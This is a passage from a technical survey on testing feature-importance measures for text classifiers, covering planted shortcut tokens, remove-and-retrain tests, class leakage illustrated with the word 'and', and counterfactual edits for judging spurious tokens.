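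The input times gradient results for BERT also help interpret the scores for "eastwood". On single tokens in SST-2, this measure ranks the planted token first in 29% of texts, yet the token's mean rank is 17. Its average rank in the other 71% must therefore be about 23, which is near the bottom because the sentences average about 20 tokens. The measure seems to give the planted token a large score with the wrong sign, so its low score for "eastwood" is poor evidence that the name doesn't affect the model's prediction. The gradient norm's high score is better evidence that the model is sensitive to the name, though it doesn't show which label the name makes more likely.

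All of these figures come from one training run per model. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, show how much runs can vary. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received 8.6% of the attention in one run and an average of 10.3% over 11 runs. In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. Those articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points between runs. In one run the model attended almost exclusively to them, and that run alone would have made attention look like an excellent measure.

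### Highlights on features the model ignores

Precision at $k$ is measured on texts that contain the shortcut, with a model that uses it, so a measure that highlighted any unusual token would also score well. To test for false alarms, one could plant the same tokens in texts given to the model trained on the original data. That model never learned the shortcut, so the tokens should get no special score. Bastings and colleagues do not report this check.

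Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a similar experiment on images. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. Some training sets contained an artificial signal that always appeared with one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to images of other classes caused the model to assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if fewer than 10% were reassigned.

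For dog breeds, gradient maps from models that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.71 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Maps from normal models shown the same tagged images scored 0.76, so the gradient highlighted the tag about equally whether or not the model used it. Three other measures, including integrated gradients, also gave nearly equal scores for the two kinds of model. For the blurred background, the maps matched poorly even when models relied on it, with similarities of only 0.13 to 0.35.

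Text has no direct counterpart to these maps, but the result is a reason to include a control. If a measure scores "and" highly, it helps to compare that score with the word's score in a model that cannot have learned the correlation, such as one trained on data where "and" is equally common in both classes.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In a planted test the experimenter knows which token to look for. A developer inspecting a real model often doesn't, so Adebayo and colleagues also studied how people use explanations. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants were warned about possible spurious signals and others were not. They saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions:

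- SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image.
- TCAV, which measures how sensitive the model is to a concept that the user has named in advance.
- Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on the prediction.

The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
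|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants who saw an explanation gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. The explanations made them more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale and hardly a rejection. Only a warning combined with TCAV lowered the median to 2. One-point differences need some caution, though, because warned participants who saw only predictions rated the shortcut model above the normal one.

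*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to evaluate explanations when the signal is unknown, and finds that some may be effective. Neither paper settles how well people would do with text. A map can show "and" as clearly as a hospital tag, but people expect "and" in every review and may dismiss the shading as noise.

### From a planted token to "and"

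Language models readily learn to rely on a token that appears with only one label. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through a small set of added weights. Adding one date per text to training texts of a single class was enough to make the model rely on the dates. When they added such a date to all 25,000 test texts, the model assigned 24,686 of them to that class.

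"And" is a much weaker signal than a planted shortcut. In the fictitious dataset, 60% of the sentences containing it are positive, and it competes with words that express sentiment. Bastings and colleagues allow real words as shortcuts only if the data contain no counterexamples, which excludes "and". Their results show which measures find a token that overrides everything else in the text. A measure could find such a token and still be too noisy to score a minor influence correctly.

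It would also be wrong to require "and" to rank first. In the linear model, "excellent" has a weight of 1.44 and "and" has a weight of 0.81, so a faithful measure should rank "excellent" higher. Under precision at 1, that correct ranking would be scored as a failure to find "and".

Accuracy also fails as a check that a model uses the planted shortcut. If someone inserts a neutral word into 60% of positive texts and 40% of negative ones, at random within each class, the ideal weight for its presence is $\log 2.25 = 0.81$, as for "and". In a text with a logit of 3, removing the word lowers the probability of "positive" from 95% to 90% and leaves the predicted label unchanged. The label changes only if the logit was between 0 and 0.81, so a model can use the word in every text with almost no visible effect on accuracy.

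The closest published test on film reviews is *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025). They replaced actors' names in IMDB reviews so that one actor appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the edited reviews. With shortcuts in only 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "negative" actor, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor.

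They also weakened the link between name and label. Each name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews, or about 25, and only 80% of those reviews were in the expected class. Inserting the name into reviews of the opposite class still lowered accuracy by 4 points. A name with these counts has a $z$ of about 3, well below the corrected threshold of 4.96 that Gardner and colleagues used. A model can therefore learn a correlation that a test of token counts with a strict threshold would miss.

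To compare importance measures, Eshuijs and colleagues scored the "negative" actor's name and a random name in the same 1,000 positive reviews, then checked how well the scores distinguished the two names. This design suits weak shortcuts because the actor's name doesn't have to outrank every other word. LIME and their own measure, which traces the output of selected attention heads back to the tokens, separated the names better than integrated gradients. But the comparison used only names that always appeared with one label, so it doesn't show which measure detects a weaker link.

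Zhou and colleagues offer a way to work out how much credit a planted feature should get when it has competition. In an experiment on bird photographs, they kept each original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, then added a feature, such as a watermark, that matched the new label. Let $a(\cdot)$ be the accuracy available from the planted feature $M$, the original content $O$, both or neither. The Shapley value of the planted feature is

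$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\right]$$

With two equally common classes and a classifier that gets everything right, $a(\varnothing) = 0.5$ and $a(M) = a(M \cup O) = 1$, while $a(O)$ is at most $r$. The planted feature's share of the total is then at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. SHAP's scores for the watermark fell as $r$ rose, as they should. None of the measures, including SHAP, showed this pattern for the other planted features, such as blurring and changes in hue.

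The same formula gives a rough target for a word like "and". If the word alone predicts 60% of labels, the rest of the text predicts 90%, and adding the word to the rest doesn't improve accuracy, then the word's value is 0.05 and the rest's is 0.35, so the word's fair share is 12.5%. This is a share of accuracy over the dataset, so it can't be used as the correct score for any single text.

More recent tests with images vary the strength of the shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) raises the share of images with a planted shortcut from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. As the models came to rely on the shortcut, the paper's own measure gave less importance to the real content. The correlations between scores and reliance were 0.85 and 0.82 on the two datasets tested. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) instead adds counterexamples to the training data, and finds that the shortcut's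 trace in the attribution maps weakens as more are added.

For text, a test with a weakly predictive token would need to do the following:

1. Insert a neutral word into real reviews at several strengths, from no lean at all to a lean like that of "and", and keep the reviews' own labels so that the sentiment words still compete.
2. Train several models at each strength, and measure how much each relies on the word by swapping it for a matched neutral word and recording the change in the logit.
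3. Check whether the importance scores rise and fall with that reliance, including whether they stay near zero when the model ignores the word.
4. Include a control word that is equally frequent but has no lean, and count how often the measure scores it as highly as the planted one.

No published study of text classifiers seems to combine all four steps. The second step would favour occlusion, because occlusion also changes a word and records the output. Comparing the scores with the ideal weight of 0.81 avoids this bias, because that weight comes from the data alone. However, this comparison works only for models that have learned a weight close to 0.81.

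## Testing a measure by masking tokens and retraining

Experimenters can plant a shortcut in the data and check whether an importance measure finds it. For ordinary reviews, they can instead mask the tokens that the measure ranks highest, retrain the model, and compare it with one trained with the same number of random tokens masked. If the model needs the highest-ranked tokens, it should do worse without them than without the random ones.

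In 2019 Hooker and colleagues turned this idea into a test for images called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Madsen and colleagues adapted it to text:

1. Train a classifier and score every token in the training and test texts.
2. In each text, replace the 10% of tokens with the highest scores by a mask token.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its performance on the masked test texts.
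4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on, up to 100%.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen tokens and compare the two performance curves.

If the measure's curve lies below the random curve, the measure has identified tokens that the classifier needs to perform well. In a 20-token SST sentence, the first step masks two tokens, so it masks "and" only if the measure ranks that word first or second.

Rerunning the original model on masked texts would take less compute than retraining, but its output may be unreliable when many tokens are missing. Retraining lets the model adapt, but the retrained model is no longer the one the developer wanted to explain. ROAR therefore tests how well a measure works for a type of model on a given dataset. Madsen and colleagues train each model with five random seeds to see how much the results vary.

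### Redundant sentiment words

Sentiment data cause a problem for ROAR because reviewers repeat themselves. Madsen and colleagues use the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the model relies on "great" and a faithful measure ranks that word first. With "great" masked, a retrained model can still infer the sentiment from "liked". Because the original model didn't rely on "liked", a faithful measure gives it a low score, and ROAR may mask "movie" next. Performance then stays high even though the measure is faithful. If masking by importance lowers performance no more than random masking does, the cause could therefore be either a poor measure or redundant data.

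Recursive ROAR recomputes the scores at every step. After masking the top 10% and retraining, it uses the new model to score the remaining tokens, then masks the next 10% while keeping the earlier masks. Since the new model has to rely on "liked", a faithful measure now ranks that word first.

Madsen and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, four of which contained the same information about the label. They used the weights of a linear model as importance scores. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing the four informative features first, while plain ROAR did worse. On diabetes detection from health records averaging over 2,000 tokens, the gradient norm did better than random masking only under Recursive ROAR.

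Masking 10% at a time is a compromise, because two redundant words can both survive a step that removes many tokens at once. With RoBERTa and integrated gradients on the diabetes records, performance fell to 65% after the first step, which masked about 51 tokens. Masking one token at a time and retraining after each one lowered it to 55% after ten tokens.

### RACU and the film-review results

Madsen and colleagues summarise the two curves in a single number, the relative area between curves (RACU). Let $r_0, \dots, r_I$ be the masking ratios from 0% to 100%, $p_i$ the performance after masking by importance, and $b_i$ the performance after random masking. Then

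$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \frac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\left[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\right]}{\sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \frac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\left[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\right]}$$

The numerator is the area between the random curve and the measure's curve, counted as negative wherever the measure does worse than random. The denominator is the area a measure would get if performance dropped immediately to its level on fully masked text.

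Suppose random masking gives accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% at masking ratios of 0%, 50% and 100%, and masking by importance gives 90%, 60% and 50%. The numerator is 5 and the denominator is 20, so RACU is 25%.

The table gives the Recursive ROAR results for film reviews, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | SST, LSTM | SST, RoBERTa | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
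| Attention | 15.7% (13.3 to 18.1) | – | 29.8% (26.4 to 34.8) | – |
| Gradient norm | 7.6% (5.6 to 9.9) | 26.1% (23.9 to 27.7) | 3.1% (−0.2 to 5.5) | 25.4% (23.4 to 28.5) |
| Input times gradient | 28.0% (23.6 to 33.6) | 18.6% (14.0 to 22.7) | 28.4% (27.5 to 29.4) | 16.9% (13.9 to 18.0) |
| Integrated gradients | 37.8% (32.5 to 42.4) | 32.9% (31.4 to 34.7) | 32.5% (31.5 to 33.4) | 35.1% (33.4 to 37.5) |

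Integrated gradients have the highest score in every column, though for the LSTM on IMDB their interval overlaps with attention's. They are also slow to compute. For RoBERTa on IMDB, the reported running time was 2 hours and 10 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for the gradient norm.

The gradient norm is barely distinguishable from random masking for the LSTM on IMDB, although Bastings and colleagues found that it reliably identified single planted tokens in LSTMs.

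Most of the drop in performance came in the first 10% or 20% of masking. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the measures rank the most important tokens best and become noisy further down the ranking, where a weak cue like "and" would often be.

### The thought experiment about "and"

Madsen and colleagues found that performance sometimes rises as more tokens are masked, which should not happen if masking only removed information. Their importance scores explain the model's output for the gold label, so the choice of tokens to mask depends on that label. The retrained model can then learn to infer the label from the remaining tokens, an effect they call class leakage.

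They illustrate it with "and" in SST. Suppose that "and" appears more often in positive sentences, so that its presence or absence is enough to classify 60% of sentences correctly, and that the measure ranks it high in positive sentences but not in negative ones. The table uses a fictitious dataset with this correlation and 2,500 sentences in each class. It shows what happens to the best rule based only on whether "and" is visible.

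| Where "and" is masked | Positive sentences with visible "and" | Negative sentences with visible "and" | Best rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1,500 | 1,000 | "and" means positive | 60% |
| A third of the positive sentences with "and" | 1,000 | 1,000 | None | 50% |
| All positive sentences | 0 | 1,000 | "and" means negative | 70% |
| All sentences | 0 | 0 | None | 50% |

In the third row, every sentence with a visible "and" is negative. The rule gets those 1,000 sentences and all 2,500 positive sentences right, for an accuracy of 70% (3,500 out of 5,000). Masking 10% of tokens at random would leave the original rule with an accuracy of about 59%. A measure that correctly found "and" in every positive sentence would therefore look worse than choosing tokens at random.

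At the next step of Recursive ROAR, the retrained model treats "and" as evidence for the negative label. A faithful measure should now rank "and" high in negative sentences, and masking it there lowers the rule's accuracy to 50%. Madsen and colleagues warn that this correction isn't guaranteed. The measure may be imperfect, "and" may not reach the top of every ranking, and the other tokens masked in the same step can also leak the label.

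The size of the leak depends on how common the word is. Let $a$ be the share of positive sentences that contain a positive-leaning token, and $b$ the share of negative ones. With equal classes, the best single-token rule has an accuracy of $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$ before masking and $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{b}{2}$ after masking in positive sentences only. Masking therefore raises accuracy if $a < 2b$. For "excellent", with $a = 6.4\%$ and $b = 1.6\%$, accuracy falls from 52.4% to 50.8%. Common words that lean only slightly toward one class, including many function words, leak much more.

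All this is a thought experiment, not a result from SST. Madsen and colleagues saw leakage mainly in bAbI, a set of artificial question-answering tasks about short stories. RoBERTa's performance on the third bAbI task rose slightly when 60% of the tokens were masked. They also saw leakage in SNLI with the LSTM under plain ROAR. They report no such rise for SST or IMDB and find it somewhat encouraging that real datasets seem less affected. But leakage can slow a fall in performance without causing a rise, so a steadily falling curve doesn't rule it out.

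### Masks that give away the word

The calculation assumes that masking "and" hides it from the model completely. But a model may guess the masked word from its context, particularly RoBERTa, which was pretrained to fill in masked words. For example, "and" is easy to guess when the mask falls between "funny" and "moving".

Suppose the model always recognises a masked "and". Masking the word only in positive sentences leaves 1,500 positive sentences with a masked slot and 1,000 negative sentences with a visible "and", so the model can classify all of these correctly. Guessing "negative" for the rest adds 1,500 correct answers and brings accuracy to 80%. Masking the word in all sentences puts the slot in 1,500 positive and 1,000 negative sentences. Accuracy then returns to 60%, because the slot gives the model the same information as the word did. A real model won't recognise every slot, so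 these figures are upper limits.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes the general problem using mutual information, $I$, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the pattern of masked positions and $x'$ the masked input. The information that the retrained model can use is

$$I(C; x') = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

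The test is meant to measure $I(C; x' \mid M)$, the class information in the surviving features. $I(C; M)$ is the class information in the mask itself. The last term offsets $I(C; M)$ to the extent that the masked input hides where the masks are. A special mask token shows exactly where they are, so the last term is zero and the information in the mask counts in full. The positions of the masks can reveal information about the class, but their number reveals little because ROAR masks the same share of tokens in each text.

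For images, the paper proposes a remedy called ROAD (remove and debias). According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), ROAD fills the gaps by noisy linear interpolation, which hides the positions of the removed pixels. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still reports ROAD results, for three image classifiers. ROAD has no obvious equivalent for text, because the average of two neighbouring words isn't a word, and a language model that filled the gap from context would often put "and" back.

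According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), ROAD also does not fix a separate weakness, which is that its results change when an importance map is processed in ways unrelated to the model, such as smoothing.

### Whether leakage can flatter a measure

Madsen and colleagues claim that leakage can make a measure look less faithful than it is, but never more. For a single measure under ROAR, the reasoning is sound. Leakage gives the retrained model extra information about the label, which a well-trained model uses or ignores, so performance goes up or stays the same. Lower performance gives a higher RACU score, so leakage cannot raise the score.

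The claim is less reassuring for comparisons between measures. If only one of two measures leaks, the other can score higher despite being less faithful, just as random masking beat a correct measure in the "and" example. Leakage also makes low scores hard to interpret. Recursive ROAR was meant to settle whether a poor result came from the measure or from the data. But for integrated gradients, RACU was −28% with RoBERTa on the third bAbI task and −14% with the LSTM on SNLI, and we can't tell from these scores alone how much of the shortfall is due to leakage.

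The claim also depends on retraining. A fixed model might label a sentence positive if it contains "and" and negative otherwise. If "and" is masked only in positive sentences, this model mislabels all of them, as well as the 1,000 negative sentences that still contain the word, so its accuracy is 30%. A retrained model gets 70% on the same texts because it learns the reversed rule. Masking that uses the gold label therefore makes a measure look worse when the model is retrained and better when it isn't.

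This is how signed occlusion could score 171% in later tests by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, which used no retraining. The highest score in those tests was 187%, from a beam search that looks directly for the masking order most damaging to performance.

### Tests that keep the top tokens

The opposite test keeps only the highest-scoring tokens and measures how well a model performs with them. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) keep the top 1%, 2% and so on of each input and plot the resulting performance as an inclusion curve. To avoid retraining for each measure, they train one evaluator on randomly masked inputs. The evaluator isn't trained on any measure's own masks, so it can't learn what those masks reveal.

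Leakage is still possible. Jethani and colleagues call a measure class-dependent if its scores for an input change with the class being explained. Measures such as LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are class-dependent. They prove that when such a measure is used to explain the gold label, the features it selects can predict that label better than the full input does. This happens because evidence against the gold label gets low scores and is left out of the selected features.

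If every other word in the "and" example is neutral and one token is kept from each 20-word sentence, a signed measure keeps "and" in the positive sentences that contain it. In negative sentences it keeps a neutral word, because "and" has a negative score there. An evaluator trained on random single tokens treats "and" as evidence for "positive" and any other word as very slight evidence for "negative". It classifies 1,500 positive and all 2,500 negative sentences correctly, an accuracy of 80%, although the best possible accuracy on the full sentences is only 60%. The average log-likelihood, the score that Jethani and colleagues use, also rises, from −0.67 on the full sentences to −0.64 on the kept tokens.

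| Test | Accuracy in the "and" example (60% with full text) | Effect of using the gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Mask top tokens, retrain | 70% | Measure looks worse |
| Mask top tokens, keep the original model | 30% | Measure looks better |
| Keep top tokens, retrain | 80% | Measure looks better |
| Keep top tokens, evaluator trained on random masks | 80% | Measure looks better |

The same property that lowers a measure's score under ROAR raises its score on tests that keep the top tokens. If a signed measure does well on an inclusion curve and badly under ROAR, both results may be due to its use of the gold label.

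Jethani and colleagues tested seven class-dependent measures on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. On all three datasets, many of the measures scored higher with some of the features than with all of them when explaining the gold label. Part of this gain could come from an evaluator that handles partial inputs better than full ones. To judge how much, they also tested measures that don't use the label and so cannot leak it on average. Two of these also scored higher with some of the features than with all of them, each on one dataset, but the gain was smaller, so leakage seems to be the main cause.

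The same mechanism can mislead someone reading a map. In one example from Jethani and colleagues, a patient whose discharge note says "denies chest pain" has a 55% chance of returning to hospital based on that note. An explanation that leaves out "denies" could make the risk look like 80%. They also prove that a measure that explains the predicted class instead can still make that class look more likely than it is for some inputs.

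Doing well on such a test doesn't prove that a measure reflects the model either. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced EVAL-X, an evaluator that can handle any subset of the input and is meant to expose explanations that merely encode the prediction. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested it on film reviews, using explanations made of the tokens most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. These explanations used nothing from the model except its predicted labels, yet EVAL-X failed to flag them at lengths from 10 to 100 tokens. A list based on token counts could therefore include "and" and still pass, even if the model had never learned to use that word.

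### Class differences without leakage

A test can also favour one class when no label leaks. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* explained the predicted class without retraining the model. Each test altered the points of a series in two separate runs, one starting with the highest-scoring points and the other with the lowest-scoring, and compared how far the predicted probability fell. The degradation score is the average gap between the two probability curves. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a better measure.

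The paper then subtracts a penalty for differences between classes. With two classes and average scores $d_0$ and $d_1$, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{d_0 + d_1}{2} - \frac{|d_0 - d_1|}{2} = \min(d_0, d_1)$$

if both classes have equal numbers of examples and the penalty has full weight. It is just the score of the class that does worse. On one dataset of engine recordings, occlusion scored 0.205 on average and −0.001 after the adjustment. One class must therefore have scored about 0.41 and the other practically zero, so the average describes neither.

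Baer, Grau and colleagues built eight artificial datasets with the relevant signal in known locations to find out whether the importance scores or the test caused such gaps (*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, 2025). Each series had 150 points of noise plus one pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, which was stronger or longer in class 1 than in class 0. They checked the scores of three importance measures both against the known location and by altering points.

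The two checks often disagreed about which class had the better explanations. Class 1 did better in seven of the eight datasets when judged by location, but class 0 did better in six when judged by alteration. The correlations between the two checks within each dataset and class ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that the known location isn't a perfect standard, because a model may use only part of a pattern, such as the point where a level changes.

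These results are for time series, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on reviews. The same concern applies to text because masking tests there also usually report one average for both classes.

### Remedies for leakage

Explaining the predicted class instead of the gold label removes the direct source of the leak, but the masks still depend on the prediction. Suppose the original model is right about 90% of sentences, whether or not they contain "and", and the measure masks "and" wherever the model predicts "positive". The word then stays visible in 900 negative and 150 positive sentences. The rule "visible 'and' means negative" is right for 65% of sentences, compared with 70% when the masks use the gold label and 60% before masking. This leak only reveals the original model's predictions, so it cannot raise performance above what the full text allows.

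Jethani and colleagues propose measures that use the whole distribution over classes instead of a single class. Their SHAP-KL calculates Shapley values from

$$v(S) = -D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y \mid x_S)\right)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction from the tokens in $S$ is from the prediction for the full text. Tokens score well if they bring the two closer together. This stops the gold label leaking, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment of "and". For "a dull and slow film", with the word weights used earlier and no intercept, "and" scores −0.13 while "dull" and "slow" have positive scores. The word would still remain visible in such negative sentences.

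On the discharge summaries, the only text data in the experiments, the new measure, SHAP-KL, had no advantage over the other measures when they explained the predicted class. SHAP-KL scored −0.618 on the inclusion test and LIME scored −0.614, with overlapping intervals.

Using absolute scores drops the sign, which removes one cause of the asymmetry and makes masking less likely to single out one class. This may partly explain why SST and IMDB showed no clear leakage. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar list the earlier Recursive ROAR results for input times gradient and integrated gradients under the absolute versions of those measures, which suggests the earlier tests ignored the sign. Absolute scores don't help when the asymmetry comes from an interaction or from separate logits for the two classes.

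In the thought experiment, the original rule gets 60% of each class right. Masking tokens in the positive sentences and retraining produces a rule that gets 100% of the positive sentences right and 40% of the negative ones. The 70% average hides both the gain on positive sentences and the loss on negative ones. Plotting a separate accuracy curve for each class would show both, although a shift in the model's general preference for one label could produce similar curves.

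A more direct check is to recount the tokens after each masking step. The $z$ of "and", for example, goes from 10 to about −32 once the word is visible only in 1,000 negative sentences, which is easy to notice. To check the masks themselves, one could replace every surviving word with the same neutral token and train a classifier on the result. If it beats chance by more than a classifier given only the text lengths, the mask positions reveal the label. Both checks take little compute compared with the retraining that ROAR already requires.

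Madsen, Reddy and Chandar fine-tune RoBERTa partly on masked texts, so they don't need to retrain it for the test. They mask the fine-tuned model's input step by step, recomputing the importance scores each time as in Recursive ROAR. The model never trains on masks chosen by an importance measure, so it can't learn what those masks reveal about the label. The test also applies to the model that the developer will use, and only the test texts need scoring.

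One check compared the model's internal values on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. Only models fine-tuned with masks passed consistently, though passing can't prove that the masked texts are normal input for the model.

On SST-2, all three measures that appear in both studies scored higher than under Recursive ROAR:

| Measure | Recursive ROAR | Fine-tuning with masks |
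|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 26.1% | 40.4% |
| Input times gradient, absolute | 18.6% | 23.5% |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 32.9% | 45.3% |

Less leakage would produce this pattern, but so would a model whose gradients are more informative because it has learned to cope with missing words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar consider both explanations likely. They also attribute narrower confidence intervals to the absence of leakage. But in their figures for SST-2 and the second bAbI task, the interval is narrower in only two of six comparisons. The three measures rank in the same order in both columns, so any leakage on SST did not change which came first.

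The method doesn't stop signed scores from exceeding 100%. Developers also have to decide to use it before training, so one with a classifier already in use would have to fine-tune it again before testing any measure on it. Models fine-tuned this way needed roughly twice as many passes through the data.

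## Judging whether a flagged token is spurious

When an importance measure flags the word "and", a developer can edit real sentences to test whether the model relies on it, and check a second dataset to see whether it goes with the same label there. Whether the model should use the word depends on what "spurious" means, and researchers define the term in different ways.

### Editing the token in real sentences

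To test reliance, take real sentences, change only the token and record how far the logit moves. The developer can make three kinds of edit:

- Delete the token: "a funny and moving film" becomes "a funny moving film".
- Swap it for something that does the same job, such as "as well as".
- Insert it where it was absent: "a funny, moving film" becomes "a funny and moving film".

The averages should be separate for positive and negative sentences. The same kind of edit to a control word, such as swapping "which" for "that", shows how much changing any function word moves the output.

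Deletion and insertion can give different results for the same model because they are applied to different sentences. We can see this by applying both edits to the fictitious dataset of 5,000 sentences, using the earlier model in which "and" adds 1 to the logit only if the sentence contains praise.

| Edit | Average change, positive sentences | Average change, negative sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "and" where it occurs | −0.93 | −0.70 |
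| Insert "and" where it is absent | +0.60 | +0.20 |

Sentences that already contain "and" usually contain praise as well, so deleting it has the larger effect. In a linear model that gave "and" a weight of 0.81, all four changes would have a size of 0.81.

Detecting a weak cue requires a large sample. If swapping the token moves the logit by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average is one standard error from zero with 25 sentences and four standard errors from zero with 400.

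### Removal counterfactuals

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this kind of test. They worked mainly with MNLI, an inference dataset similar to SNLI, and trained BERT and RoBERTa with three random seeds each. Their method has four stages:

1. GPT-4o reads training texts without labels and proposes patterns that might be shortcuts. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
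2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
3. A screen looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different gold label. The pattern passes if the model predicts the associated label more often there than in texts without the pattern.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern but keep the label. The code confirms the removal, and a second language model checks the label.

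For each original text $x$ and rewritten text $x'$, they compute the change in the probability of the associated label $y$:

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

A pattern counts as exploited if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept their label.

Ten patterns reached the last stage. BERT exploited nine of them and RoBERTa six, and these results were the same for every seed. The table shows four of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

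| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average drop | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 points | Yes | No |
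| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | No | No |

The drops seem to be for BERT, since RoBERTa's drop for the third pattern stayed below 3 points. That pattern is the only one of the ten with "and" in it. Removing "never" may account for the whole drop.

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this example supports it poorly. The drop of 7.4 points is about as large as the one for negation, and the pattern failed only the test of statistical significance, which used 27 pairs of texts. They calculate that this test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The agreement between seeds is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every model was tested on the same rewrites.

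They also ran the method on sentiment, using BERT and one seed. Ten patterns survived the filter in each of SST-2 and IMDB, and all were lists of words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful" or phrases such as "not enough". Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred often enough to test. BERT exploited none of these, with average shifts of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

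Ravuru and Srivastava expected this outcome, reasoning that sentiment words are what the task measures. But the near-zero shift may result from how the test is designed. A rewrite that removes "excellent" and keeps the review positive will usually contain other praise, so if a model relies on both "excellent" and its replacement, its prediction will barely change. Another of their results suggests that BERT does use what these words express. When they erased the directions linked to the IMDB patterns from the model's internal representation, accuracy fell from 92% to 72%.

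The right edit therefore depends on the word. Swapping "and" for "as well as" keeps the sentiment, so if the prediction consistently shifts more than it does under the control edits, that suggests the model relies on the word itself. Replacing "excellent" with a neutral adjective such as "recent" shows whether the model uses the praise, whereas swapping in another compliment only shows whether it scores the two compliments differently.

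### Comparing datasets and swapping synonyms

A word can affect the model's predictions because of the subject of the training texts. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-step method for finding such words.

The method first scores every token by the attention that BERT's final layer gives it. The score is positive if the model predicts "positive" for the sentence and negative otherwise. The method then averages each token's scores over the dataset and penalises rare tokens.

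Next, they score the tokens with the same model on a second dataset, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtract the second set from the first. A token with a high score in film reviews and a low one in restaurant reviews is a likely shortcut. The difference should be large for "Spielberg" and small for "great".

This step also catches words like "delicious", which express sentiment but suit only one kind of review. The last step therefore replaces each remaining token with synonyms and discards tokens whose replacement hardly changes the model's accuracy. In one kitchen-product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

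Three crowdworkers then judged whether each flagged word determined the sentiment of its sentences. The table gives the share of flagged words they considered true shortcuts.

| Dataset | Step | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Importance only | 0% | 2% |
| SST-2 | After comparing datasets | 10% | 4% |
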